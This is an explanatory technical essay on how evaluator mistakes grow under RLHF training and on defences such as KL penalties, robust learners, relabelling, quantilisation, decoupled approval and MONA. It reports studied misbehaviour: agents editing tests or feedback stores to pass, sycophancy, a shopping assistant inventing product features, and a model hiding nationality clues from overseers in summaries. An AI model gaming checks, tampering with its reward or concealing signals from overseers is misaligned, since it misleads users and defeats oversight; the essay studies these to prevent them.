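The contamination fraction ε describes a whole dataset or training run. Users see only the trained policy's responses, so what matters to them is how often the evaluator is wrong about those. Write e(x, y) for the chance that the evaluator misjudges response y to prompt x. The *error rate under a policy* π is then

ε(π) = Σ π(y|x) · e(x, y), summed over responses and averaged over prompts

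Training for approval leads the policy to give fewer of the good responses that the evaluator wrongly rejects and more of the bad ones that it wrongly approves. An *exploitable false positive* is a bad response that the evaluator approves and that the policy can learn to produce.

### Three ways the error rate can rise

The evaluator may keep making the same kinds of mistakes, at the same rates, while the policy produces more of the responses it misjudges. Suppose every flattering response has a fault, people miss the fault half the time, and they judge everything else correctly. If training raises flattering responses from 1% to 20% of the output, ε(π) rises from 0.5% to 10%.

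The policy's behaviour can also change the evaluator. If people come to trust the flattering system and now miss 80% of the faults, ε(π) reaches 16%. The total rise since the reference policy μ has two parts:

ε(π) − ε(μ) = Σ (π − μ) · e_before + Σ π · (e_after − e_before)

In this example, the first sum, 9.5 percentage points, comes from the policy's movement, and the second, 6 points, comes from the changed judgment. The same distinction appears in research on *performative prediction*, in which predictive models change the data they are meant to predict. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a deployed model can influence both which inputs appear and which outcomes follow from them.

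*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a formal model of changing judgment. In the model, a system's actions can alter a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates them at +100. Over three steps, his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore show him conspiracy theories whenever it has more than two steps.

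The true reward in this example is hard to identify, because Bob's original self never wants the system to show him such material and his later self always does. Using only his first ratings removes the incentive to change him, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that most people would welcome, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which ratings should count. Contamination models assume an answer, because they need a clean distribution to compare the data with.

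Evaluators may also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the reward model can learn a systematic shift in raters' state, which policy training then amplifies. The size of this effect in real systems is unknown.

Finally, the policy may alter the channel that carries the judgment. A coding agent graded by automatic tests could edit the tests so that they always pass. The recorded score would then be false even if the person who wrote the tests made no mistake. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) lists such reward tampering among the behaviours that models may develop after learning simpler forms of reward hacking. If an edit affects the score of only one response, that response is another exploitable false positive, but an edit that persists can make every later score unreliable, and ε(π)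 can jump from almost zero to almost one.

### How far training can amplify a fixed mistake

When the evaluator's mistakes are fixed, there is a simple limit on how common they can become. Suppose a developer trains the policy directly on the evaluator's score r̂(x, y), which lies between 0 and R. The best policy for the KL-penalised objective is then

π(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's responses to x. Scores are never below 0, so Z(x) is at least 1. They are never above R, so exp(r̂/β) is at most e^(R/β). It follows that π(y|x) ≤ e^(R/β) · μ(y|x) for every response. Multiplying both sides by e(x, y) and adding up gives

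ε(π) ≤ e^(R/β) · ε(μ)

The bounded score and the exact form of the best policy limit the coverage ratio between the two policies to e^(R/β). A small KL divergence alone would not limit this ratio.

Suppose R = 1, and falsely approved responses make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output and score 1 point more than all others. Training then multiplies the odds of such a response by e^(1/β).

| β | e^(1/β) | Upper bound on their share | Their actual share |
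|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | None below 100% | 95.7% |

The falsely approved responses reach half of the output at β ≈ 0.145. If the developer removes nine tenths of these responses from the reference policy before training, they still make up 69% of the output at β = 0.1. To keep them to about 2% at the same β, the developer would have to start with a reference policy that produces them one time in a million.

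Evaluator errors become common more slowly when the system draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the N responses is misjudged is at most N · ε(μ). In the example, the share of returned responses that are falsely approved is 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000.

Whether a flaw spreads at all depends on how its scores compare with the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition. (Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) Let q be the share of the reference policy's responses to a prompt that have the flaw. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r̂/β) over those responses and m₀ the average over the others. Training changes the share by

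q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

so the flaw spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because these are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose 99% of flawed responses score 0, the other 1% score 2, and every sound response scores 0.1. Flawed responses then score lower on average, and at β = 1 training makes them slightly rarer. At β = 0.2, training multiplies their odds by about 134. A developer who checks only a lightly trained policy could conclude that training removes the flaw.

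Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score replies to users who held false beliefs. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected them, and selecting the highest-scoring of N replies made agreement more common on those prompts.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the average error in the score under the trained policy π. The bound is the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. When the reward model's data come from the reference policy μ on the same prompts, this coefficient is the square root of the mean of (π/μ)² over responses drawn from μ. If the extra point in the β = 0.1 example is entirely undeserved, the root-mean-square error is 0.032 and the coefficient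 is 30.2. The bound is then 0.957, almost exactly the true average error under π. Before training, the average error was 0.001, small enough for most audits to miss.

A larger β limits the damage but does not correct the scores. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs have no explicit KL penalty. Without one, the bound above gives no protection.

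If someone can detect the flaw, they can subtract a penalty from the score of any response that has it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that keeps the flaw from becoming more common is β · ln(m₁/m₀), which equals the undeserved point in the example. Their method needs a detector for responses that agree with false beliefs. They warn that any practical detector also makes mistakes, which the policy may learn to exploit.

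### What the theorems assume about the errors

Evaluator errors can depend on the policy through their content (what the wrong entries contain), their location (which entries are wrong) or their amount (how many are wrong). Robust statistics assumes independence from the policy only for the amount. Many robustness theorems let the content and location depend on almost anything, but they all limit the amount.

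*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) describes *oblivious* contamination, a model for finished datasets that lies between Huber's and strong contamination. The adversary chooses which entries to corrupt and their false values before the data are drawn. Unlike Huber's adversary, it can coordinate the false entries with one another.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversary for online learning that sees each action and its true result before deciding whether to replace the reward and the next state. The adversary can corrupt at most εK of the K episodes but is otherwise unconstrained.

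| Model | Content of the errors | Location of the errors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Drawn from a distribution chosen in advance | Random | εN on average |
| Oblivious | Chosen in advance | Chosen in advance | εN |
| Strong | Can depend on the clean data | Can depend on the clean data | At most εN |
| Zhang and colleagues, online | Can depend on the policy's actions | Can depend on the policy's actions | At most εK episodes |
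| Corruption budget, strong adversary | Can depend on the policy's actions | Can depend on the policy's actions | Total size at most C |

Errors whose content and location depend on the data can require more samples, but they do not make learning impossible. Blanc and Valiant proved an equivalence between adversaries that see the data and those that don't, provided both have the same corruption budget. Canonne and colleagues found a difference in the number of samples needed for one problem, deciding whether normally distributed data have a mean of zero or a mean at least a distance α away. With a million dimensions, ε = 1% and α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, about 215,000 samples are enough against an adversary that doesn't see the data and about a million against one that does. They also give evidence that the difference disappears for fast algorithms.

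The amount of contamination, ε, is a more serious problem. Suppose the evaluator falsely approves 0.1% of responses in the first half of an online training run and 95.7% in the second half. The overall share is about 48%, almost 500 times what an audit of the starting policy would find. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a problem in which it has at least a one-in-four chance of ending with a policy that falls short of the best policy by ε/(2(1 − γ)) or more, where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.99 and average rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can earn at most 100, and this lower bound on the shortfall is 0.05 at ε = 0.1% and 24 at ε = 48%. A corruption budget C fails in a similar way, because a permanent mistake adds to the total in every round.

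In offline learning, the amount of corruption in the dataset cannot depend on the learned policy, because people finish labelling before training begins. If 0.1% of the dataset is corrupt, that share stays at 0.1% even when ε(π) climbs to 95.7%. Mandal and colleagues handle this shift through the coverage conditions in their theorems.

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) limits the size of each error rather than the number of errors. It assumes that, for every possible pair of responses, the actual evaluator's preference probability differs from an ideal evaluator's by at most ρ. The policy generates the pairs, so the model covers policies that move towards misjudged responses. Training against the worst errors within this limit adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is proportional to ρ and grows as the relative probabilities the policy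 gives to responses move away from the reference policy's.

In one test, preference probabilities were off by up to 7.5 points. Robust training almost eliminated the policy's sensitivity to such errors, but the policy's loss against the ideal evaluator was 0.6931, or ln 2, which is the loss of a policy that has learned no preferences. Ordinary training did slightly better, with a loss of 0.6923.

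Li and colleagues also require ρ to be smaller than δ, where all of the evaluator's preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the evaluator prefers one response 95% of the time in even one comparison, δ is at most 0.05. ρ must then be below 0.05, so every preference probability must be within 5 percentage points of the ideal one. This requirement rules out cases where evaluators confidently approve bad responses.

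The theorems for corrupted comparisons also assume that the rest of the data follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If evaluators share a bias, their comparisons can fit the model perfectly with the wrong reward. Suppose that, under the true reward, a response that agrees with the user's false belief would beat a correction 30% of the time, but it actually wins 55% of the time. The fitted model then scores agreement 0.20 above correction, when the true reward puts it 0.85 below, and no individual comparison looks like an outlier.

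Whether this bias counts as contamination depends on what "clean" means. If it means whatever raters sincerely prefer, ε is zero, and the theorems guarantee a policy that satisfies those preferences, including the preference for agreement. If it means the true reward, at least 25% of the answers about agreement are corrupt, and a guarantee has to come from the rest of the data. Shapira and colleagues take the first view, describing sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution, not a failure of reward modelling.

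### Why good coverage can make a fixed mistake harmless

The amplification bound assumes the policy trains on the evaluator's score. A robust learner instead estimates a reward from all the comparisons, most of which may be correct.

Suppose that in half of all comparisons, one response is more flattering than the other. Evaluators judge flattery correctly except in medical answers, which make up 2% of those comparisons. Then only 1% of the dataset is corrupt, and 98% of the evidence about flattery is correct. If flattery has the same true value in every subject, the reward needs only one weight for it, and a robust fit can estimate that weight well. Evaluators would still approve a flattering medical answer, but the learned reward gives it a low score, so the policy gains nothing by producing it.

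This protection holds however far the policy moves. Suppose each response's feature vector has length at most 1 and the estimated weight vector is within 0.05 of the true one. Two feature vectors can differ by at most 2, so the estimated reward difference between any two responses is off by at most 0.1. A policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward therefore gets a true reward at most 0.1 below the best possible. Under uniform coverage and low enough contamination, Mandal and colleagues can bound the error in the weights even when an attacker chooses the most exploitable mistakes, so an exploitable false positive in the data does not by itself refute their theorem.

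Something similar may happen in neural networks, which have no fixed list of features. Harris and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, fits simple functions first. If the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of the feedback, the trained model may not fit scattered errors. They cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. This tendency is harmful when the errors follow a simple rule, such as "agreement is good", because that rule explains many labels.

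The defence also depends on using the right set of possible rewards. If flattery is harmless in most subjects but dangerous in medicine, the learner needs a separate weight for flattery in medical answers, but every comparison that bears on this weight is wrong.

### When every comparison about a feature is wrong

A short calculation for a one-step problem shows why the uniform-coverage theorem cannot apply in such a case. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and one feature measures flattery. The two responses differ in flattery in a share p of the comparisons, and in each of these the recorded answer is the opposite of what a clean evaluator would have given.

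The flattery feature lies between −1 and 1, so two responses can differ by at most 2, and the squared difference is at most 4. In all other comparisons, it is zero. The average squared difference is therefore at most 4p. Uniform coverage requires this average to be at least ξ in every direction, so ξ ≤ 4p. All the flattery comparisons are corrupt, so ε ≥ p. Therefore

ξ ≤ 4p ≤ 4ε < 5ε

and the condition ξ ≥ 5ε in Theorem 3.3 of Mandal and colleagues cannot hold. This is true for every p, so the condition fails even if flattery hardly ever matters and the rest of the data is perfect.

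The condition can fail even if evaluators are only sometimes wrong. If flattery is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the squared difference is at most 1 and ξ is at most p. The condition then fails if evaluators misjudge more than a fifth of the flattery comparisons. The raters in the earlier example, who preferred agreement 55% of the time instead of 30%, would exceed this limit.

When evaluators get every flattery comparison wrong, no better proof or algorithm can restore the guarantee. Suppose the two responses in each of these comparisons differ only in flattery. The same data could arise if flattery adds Δ to a response's value and evaluators are always right, or if it subtracts Δ and they are always wrong. A policy that flatters in a share s of its responses falls short of the best policy by (1 − s)Δ in the first case and by sΔ in the second. At least one of these shortfalls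 is Δ/2 or more, however small p is.

The pessimistic methods of Mandal and colleagues can still offer some protection, because their guarantees compare the learned policy with a target that the data cover. If the learner allows for enough corruption, its confidence set includes both the world where flattery is bad and the world where it is good, so flattering more than the reference policy does looks risky. If flattery is bad, the learner can get close to a policy that avoids it, because such a policy stays close to the reference and the data can cover it. The learner forgoes most of the benefit if flattery is good.

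This caution also limits what the learner can learn from correct labels, because the confidence set is so wide. With 100 features and ε = 0.1%, if one feature alone decides fewer than about 9% of the comparisons, the set still includes a weight of zero for that feature, even if evaluators were unanimous and right. The learner therefore cannot count on the feature having any value.

The developer must also choose ε without knowing how many answers about flattery are wrong. If ε is too low, the true reward may fall outside the confidence set, and the pessimistic learner may flatter as much as an ordinary one.

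### Collecting fresh labels

Developers can respond by repeatedly labelling the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model. If training makes a mistake more common, the next batch will contain many examples of it. In the amplification example with β = 0.2, 1,000 responses from the reference policy contain about one falsely approved response, while 1,000 from the trained policy contain about 129. The share of random pairs that contain one falsely approved response and one ordinary one rises from 0.2% to 22.5%, so poor coverage is no longer the obstacle.

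*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) turns this into a training method. It shows that, under certain conditions, the updates that maximise reward also produce responses on which the reward model performs badly. The method then trains the reward model on those responses.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of relabelling in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model and used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the gold model labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers fitted a much smaller reward model to the labels. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the policy's average gold score below zero. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the original model each time, the score stayed positive. Training the reward model on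 the labels from all rounds worked best. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

These results favour relabelling because the experiment defines the gold model's scores as the truth, so its labels are always right. Human evaluators may misjudge the new responses too. If they still misjudge every contrasting pair in the example above, relabelling raises the corrupt share of the data from 0.2% to 22.5%. In the flattery calculation, p and ε both rise, and ξ ≥ 5ε remains impossible.

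Relabelling therefore works only if evaluators recognise the faults in the new outputs, and their accuracy on old outputs can be a poor predictor of this. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are faulty. Nine in ten of these have an obvious fault, which evaluators notice 90% of the time. The others have a subtle fault, which evaluators notice 20% of the time. A faulty response loses to an ordinary one when evaluators notice the fault and wins when they don't.

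| | Reference policy | Trained policy (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults, share of output | 0.9% | Almost 0% |
| Subtle faults, share of output | 0.1% | 51% |
| Faults that evaluators notice | 83% | 20% |
| Error rate ε(π) | 0.17% | 41% |

The evaluators spot each kind of fault as reliably after training as before, but training eliminates the faults they usually notice and makes the ones they usually miss more common. If the developer collects new labels, evaluators will again prefer the subtly faulty responses 80% of the time.

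Repeated relabelling can also converge without correcting evaluator errors. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a *performatively stable* model, which does not change when retrained on the data it generates, from a *performatively optimal* one, which performs best on the data it generates. Suppose evaluators always give the falsely approved responses in the amplification example their undeserved point. If every round restarts from the reference policy with β = 0.2, the new labels match the old scores and the share of these responses stays at 12.9%, so the developer sees that the process has converged.

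If each round instead starts from the previous policy and penalises only movement away from it, the share reaches 95.7% in the second round, because two rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original model was the most robust option, even with perfect labels, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to recover.

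New labels help against tampering only if they reach the developer through a channel that the policy has not altered. If the policy has changed the evaluators, their new labels will reflect its influence. A developer who asked Bob for new ratings would learn that he now likes conspiracy theories, and retraining on those ratings would make the policy show him more conspiracy theories.

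## Why a few falsely rewarded states can defeat a learner

If an evaluator's mistakes stay in one place, a learner can go there and remain. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a model of this situation, the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, a learner moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward in each state. In the corrupt version, every state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only

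r̂(s) = Cₛ(r(s))

where Cₛ is the corruption function of that state. In an honest state, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so Cₛ turns any true reward into 1. For a language model, we can treat a prompt together with a response as a state. An exploitable false positive is then a state with a low true reward and a high observed one.

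Whether a reward is corrupt depends only on the state, so the learner's behaviour determines how often it receives a false reward. If two out of 1,000 states are corrupt and the shower is one of them, a robot that spends equal time in each state gets a false reward 0.2% of the time, while a robot that stays in the shower gets one 100% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues reject the convenient assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because all their examples violate it. In a boat-racing game, for instance, a program earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, while losing every race.

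### Every world has a mirror image

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof takes any world and constructs its mirror image. Each true reward r(s) becomes 1 − r(s), and each corruption function changes to C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is

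C⁻ₛ(1 − r(s)) = Cₛ(r(s)) = r̂(s)

which is the same as before. The learner sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. A policy that earns G over t steps in the first world therefore earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the first world and m the least. The worst policy in the first world is the best in the mirror world, where it earns t − m. The learner's regret is therefore

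- M − G in the first world
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in the first world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

For example, suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower. In one world, baking is worth 1 per step and showering is worth nothing. In the other, the values are swapped. A robot that bakes for 70 steps has a regret of 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. Dividing the time equally gives a regret of 50 in both, and no policy can guarantee less.

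This result applies the flattery argument from the previous section to every state at once. Everitt and colleagues do not find it surprising, since observed rewards carry no information if every one of them may be corrupt. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about where the corruption is.

### Two corrupt states are enough

A natural assumption is that at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also assume an easy environment, where the learner can reach every state and stay there, and where high true rewards are common. Among the risky states, which are those the designer has not made safe from corruption, at most a tenth have a true reward below 0.1, at most half have one below 0.5, and so on. Their Theorem 16 shows that two kinds of learner can still fail almost completely.

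An environment might have ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An ordinary learner explores them all, moves to the state with an observed reward of 1, and stays. But that state's true reward may be 0.1, while the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are then corrupt, and the environment is still easy because the ten true rewards are the same numbers in a different order. The learner earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1, so its average regret is 0.9.

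With n risky states, the average regret can reach 1 − 1/n, so adding correctly rewarded states makes the worst case worse. With 1,000 states, the regret can be 0.999 even though only 0.2% of the states are corrupt.

The second kind of learner allows for corrupt rewards. It starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely and treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true reward, which it tries to maximise. After exploring, it too settles on whichever state it believes is best. Whichever state it chooses, some possible world would produce the same observations but give that state a true reward of 1/n and another state a true reward of 1. The learner cannot rule out that world by revisiting states, because the observed reward in each state never changes.

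This is a worst-case result. The second learner may be right to assign such a world a low probability, and if the two corrupt states were placed at random among 1,000, the state it prefers would rarely be one of them. But in practice they are not placed at random. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the learner prefers, because the false reward leads the learner to prefer them.

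The proof also requires the rewards of different states to be unrelated. If the true reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as Mandal and colleagues assume, 998 correctly rewarded states may be enough to determine the weights and identify the two false rewards. Theorem 16 therefore does not contradict the guarantees for linear rewards. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when a learner generalises from one state to another.

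### Why the share of corrupt samples is a different assumption

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) applies Huber's model to a learner that moves between states. At each step, the reward is arbitrary with a fixed probability ε, whatever the state and action. If ε is 0.1 and the robot visits the shower 1,000 times, about 900 of the rewards are uncorrupted, and the median reward will be close to the true one. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, all 1,000 visits produce the same false reward.

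Even if only q states are corrupt, the number of corrupt samples over T steps can be anything from 0 to T, depending on how often the policy visits those states.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a text version of a boat race on a small grid. The models earned an observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden reward measured real progress round the track. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped on and off a single arrow, earning about 22 in observed reward and almost no hidden reward. There was no comparable gap between the two rewards before training.

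These models failed in a slightly different way from the one Theorem 16 describes, because completing laps could have earned them about 50 in observed reward. They found the exploit first and stopped exploring. In a second game, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this.

### Choosing at random among high scores

In the ten-state example, a learner that picks a state at random earns 0.55 per step on average, whichever two rewards are swapped. Its regret is 0.45, half that of the learner that picks the highest score. *Quantilisation* picks at random only among options that look good. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for goals that leave out something important. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

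In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the learner first visits every state. It then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In an easy environment with |S| states, at least (1 − δ)|S| of them qualify. At most q of these are corrupt, and the others are really worth δ or more. The average regret is therefore at most

1 − δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

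A higher threshold improves the honest options but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a bound of

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is 0.968, so the learner chooses among the top 3.2% of states. At most about a thirtieth of those are corrupt, and the learner's average regret is at most 0.06.

| Corrupt states | Threshold δ | Bound for quantilisation | Worst case for the two learners above |
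|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 of 100 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.999 |

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantiliser on a grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. It observed a reward of about 0.92 per step, but its true reward was at most 0.03. With δ = 0.8, the quantiliser's true reward was 0.77 with four goal tiles, 0.50 with two and 0.05 with one. Its results varied widely between runs because they depended on which tile it happened to pick.

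The true reward of 0.05 is puzzling because, with one goal tile, an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would earn 0.45 on average. Lowering δ to 0.2 raised the true reward to 0.38, but the same two tiles pass both thresholds, so the method's randomisation alone can't explain the difference.

It also matters whether the learner randomises over actions or over states. Suppose 99 actions lead to the same corrupt state and one leads to an honest state that is almost as attractive. A random action ends in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while a random choice between the two states does so only half the time. Language models have the same problem, because they can word a single misleading argument in thousands of ways. If each wording counts as a separate state, the corrupt states may outnumber the good ones.

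Taylor's original quantiliser avoids counting states by sampling from the top-scoring share of a base distribution over actions, such as human demonstrations. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the main guarantee, which is that sampling from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as common as it was in the base distribution. If falsely approved responses make up 0.1% of the base distribution, they make up at most 1% of the output. Sampling from the top hundredth raises this limit to 10%, and sampling from the top thousandth removes it. Unlike the amplification bound for the KL penalty, this limit doesn't depend on how high the false scores are.

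Carey compared quantilisers with an imitator that copied all the demonstrations and with ordinary reinforcement learning on a flawed score. The quantilisers did better than reinforcement learning in all three games. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than the imitator, so staying close to human behaviour may have provided most of the protection.

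*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimisation as a safety measure because the added safety doesn't justify making a system worse at everything it plans and does.

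### Observing a state from somewhere else

The robot in the shower can judge how good the shower is only from the reward it observes there. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-aggrandising if the observed reward is much higher than the true reward. With *decoupled feedback*, the learner can be in one state s and receive a score r̂ₛ(s′) for another state s′. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone how good showering is.

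They now assume that at most q observing states are corrupt, and that every honest observing state reports the true reward of whatever can be observed from it. The learner can then find the true reward of s′ if either

- it can observe s′ from a state known to be safe, or
- it can observe s′ from more than 2q states.

If two states may be corrupt, five observers are enough, because at least three of them are uncorrupted and agree. This works like a majority vote among annotators, except that the votes come from the states in which the learner receives its feedback. When every state meets one of the two conditions, the learner that tries to maximise true reward no longer fails, and its average regret falls to zero. This may take an extremely long time. For 25 states and four actions, with an average of five steps needed to travel between the two most distant states, the proof allows 328 billion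 steps of exploration.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption, because the learner observes each state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations could meet the conditions if the learner receives the evaluations somewhere safe, such as the laboratory that built it.

### When the error travels with the output

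The theorem covers errors caused by where feedback arrives, but not errors caused by what is being judged. If everyone who reads a faulty response approves it, all k observers of that response are corrupt. Then q is at least k, so k cannot exceed 2q, and no observer is safe. Everitt and colleagues say that misevaluations probably need different assumptions.

| Error | Judging from elsewhere | Result |
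|---|---|---|
| A coding agent has edited the tests | Run the code on an untouched copy | Removes the error |
| The tests never cover the bug | Run the code on an untouched copy | The bug still passes |
| A long conversation has won the user's trust | Show the answer to a new reader | Removes the effect of that trust |
| The answer itself is persuasive but wrong | Show the answer to a new reader | The new reader may be persuaded too |

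*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a training method. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, and a supervisor gives approval feedback on the other. Only that feedback is used to update the policy.

Suppose that honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but that tampering adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary learner receives 10 for tampering and 1 for work, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, if the policy tampers with probability p, the average score is 1 + 10p for questions about work and 10p for questions about tampering. Work therefore scores 1 higher on average, whatever p is. Uesato and colleagues prove that, if tampering adds the same amount to every score, the updates are on average the same as they would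 be without tampering.

They consider this condition too strong for many real settings. If tampering adds 10 only to its own scores, they average 10p, and tampering wins once p exceeds 10%. Decoupling can then stop a rare exploit from spreading but cannot remove a common one. If the supervisor mistakenly gives tampering an approval of 2, tampering wins at every p. The method does not correct this error because it assumes that the supervisor's judgments are accurate.

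In their main experiment, a simulated agent collected apples in a room where it could also move the blocks that stored its feedback.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
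| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |

An agent whose feedback could not be altered also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so some of the disturbances were accidental. Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, which takes long-term consequences into account and removes the incentive to set up tampering for later. Decoupling cut the remaining disturbances by roughly half or more. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test what happens when the supervisor is wrong.

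*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also ignores later rewards when training an action. The action earns its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who predicts its usefulness without seeing what it leads to. In one test, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used the summaries to decide on the applications. The data were built so that knowing the nationality improved the score. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues to nationality in its summaries, but MONA did not.

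The next experiment used a scheme related to decoupled approval, in which a separate, frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the outcome of that decision became the approval. The hidden signal came back, as the policy learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model responded to it. Moving the decision to another model did not help because the signal was in the text that model had to read.

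MONA removes the reward for plans that need several steps, but a single response that misleads the overseer still earns approval, so MONA does not prevent sycophancy. It also depends on good predictions from the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced a perfect overseer with a trained one in a game where the policy can block a camera to score twice. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. The runs were very short, so the policy may not have learned enough to cheat.

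An error that recurs whenever a particular output is rated can still be removed if the evaluator learns something that the output does not control. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on the ratings of simulated customers. When customers rated the conversation immediately, the assistant learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Satisfaction rose while the customers' true utility fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When customers gave their ratings only after seeing a simulation of what they had bought, satisfaction and true utility both rose. The simulation did not take the assistant's claims as input, so the assistant gained nothing by exaggerating.

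Farquhar and colleagues oppose this use of outcomes because a policy rewarded for outcomes may learn to manipulate them over several steps, as happened with the loan summaries. They prefer to keep approval based on foresight and find other ways to catch single misleading responses. Which danger is greater depends on the task. A shopping assistant has little influence over whether a television has 8K resolution, but a coding agent can often change the tests later used to judge its work.

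## Training experiments with random and exploitable errors

These experiments use automatic checkers rather than human evaluators. A checker might compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against a set of tests. Researchers can deliberately introduce errors into the checker and train a policy on its outputs. They keep the correct version to track the policy's true accuracy and the checker's error rate ε(π). A correct reference like this is rarely available for human evaluators.

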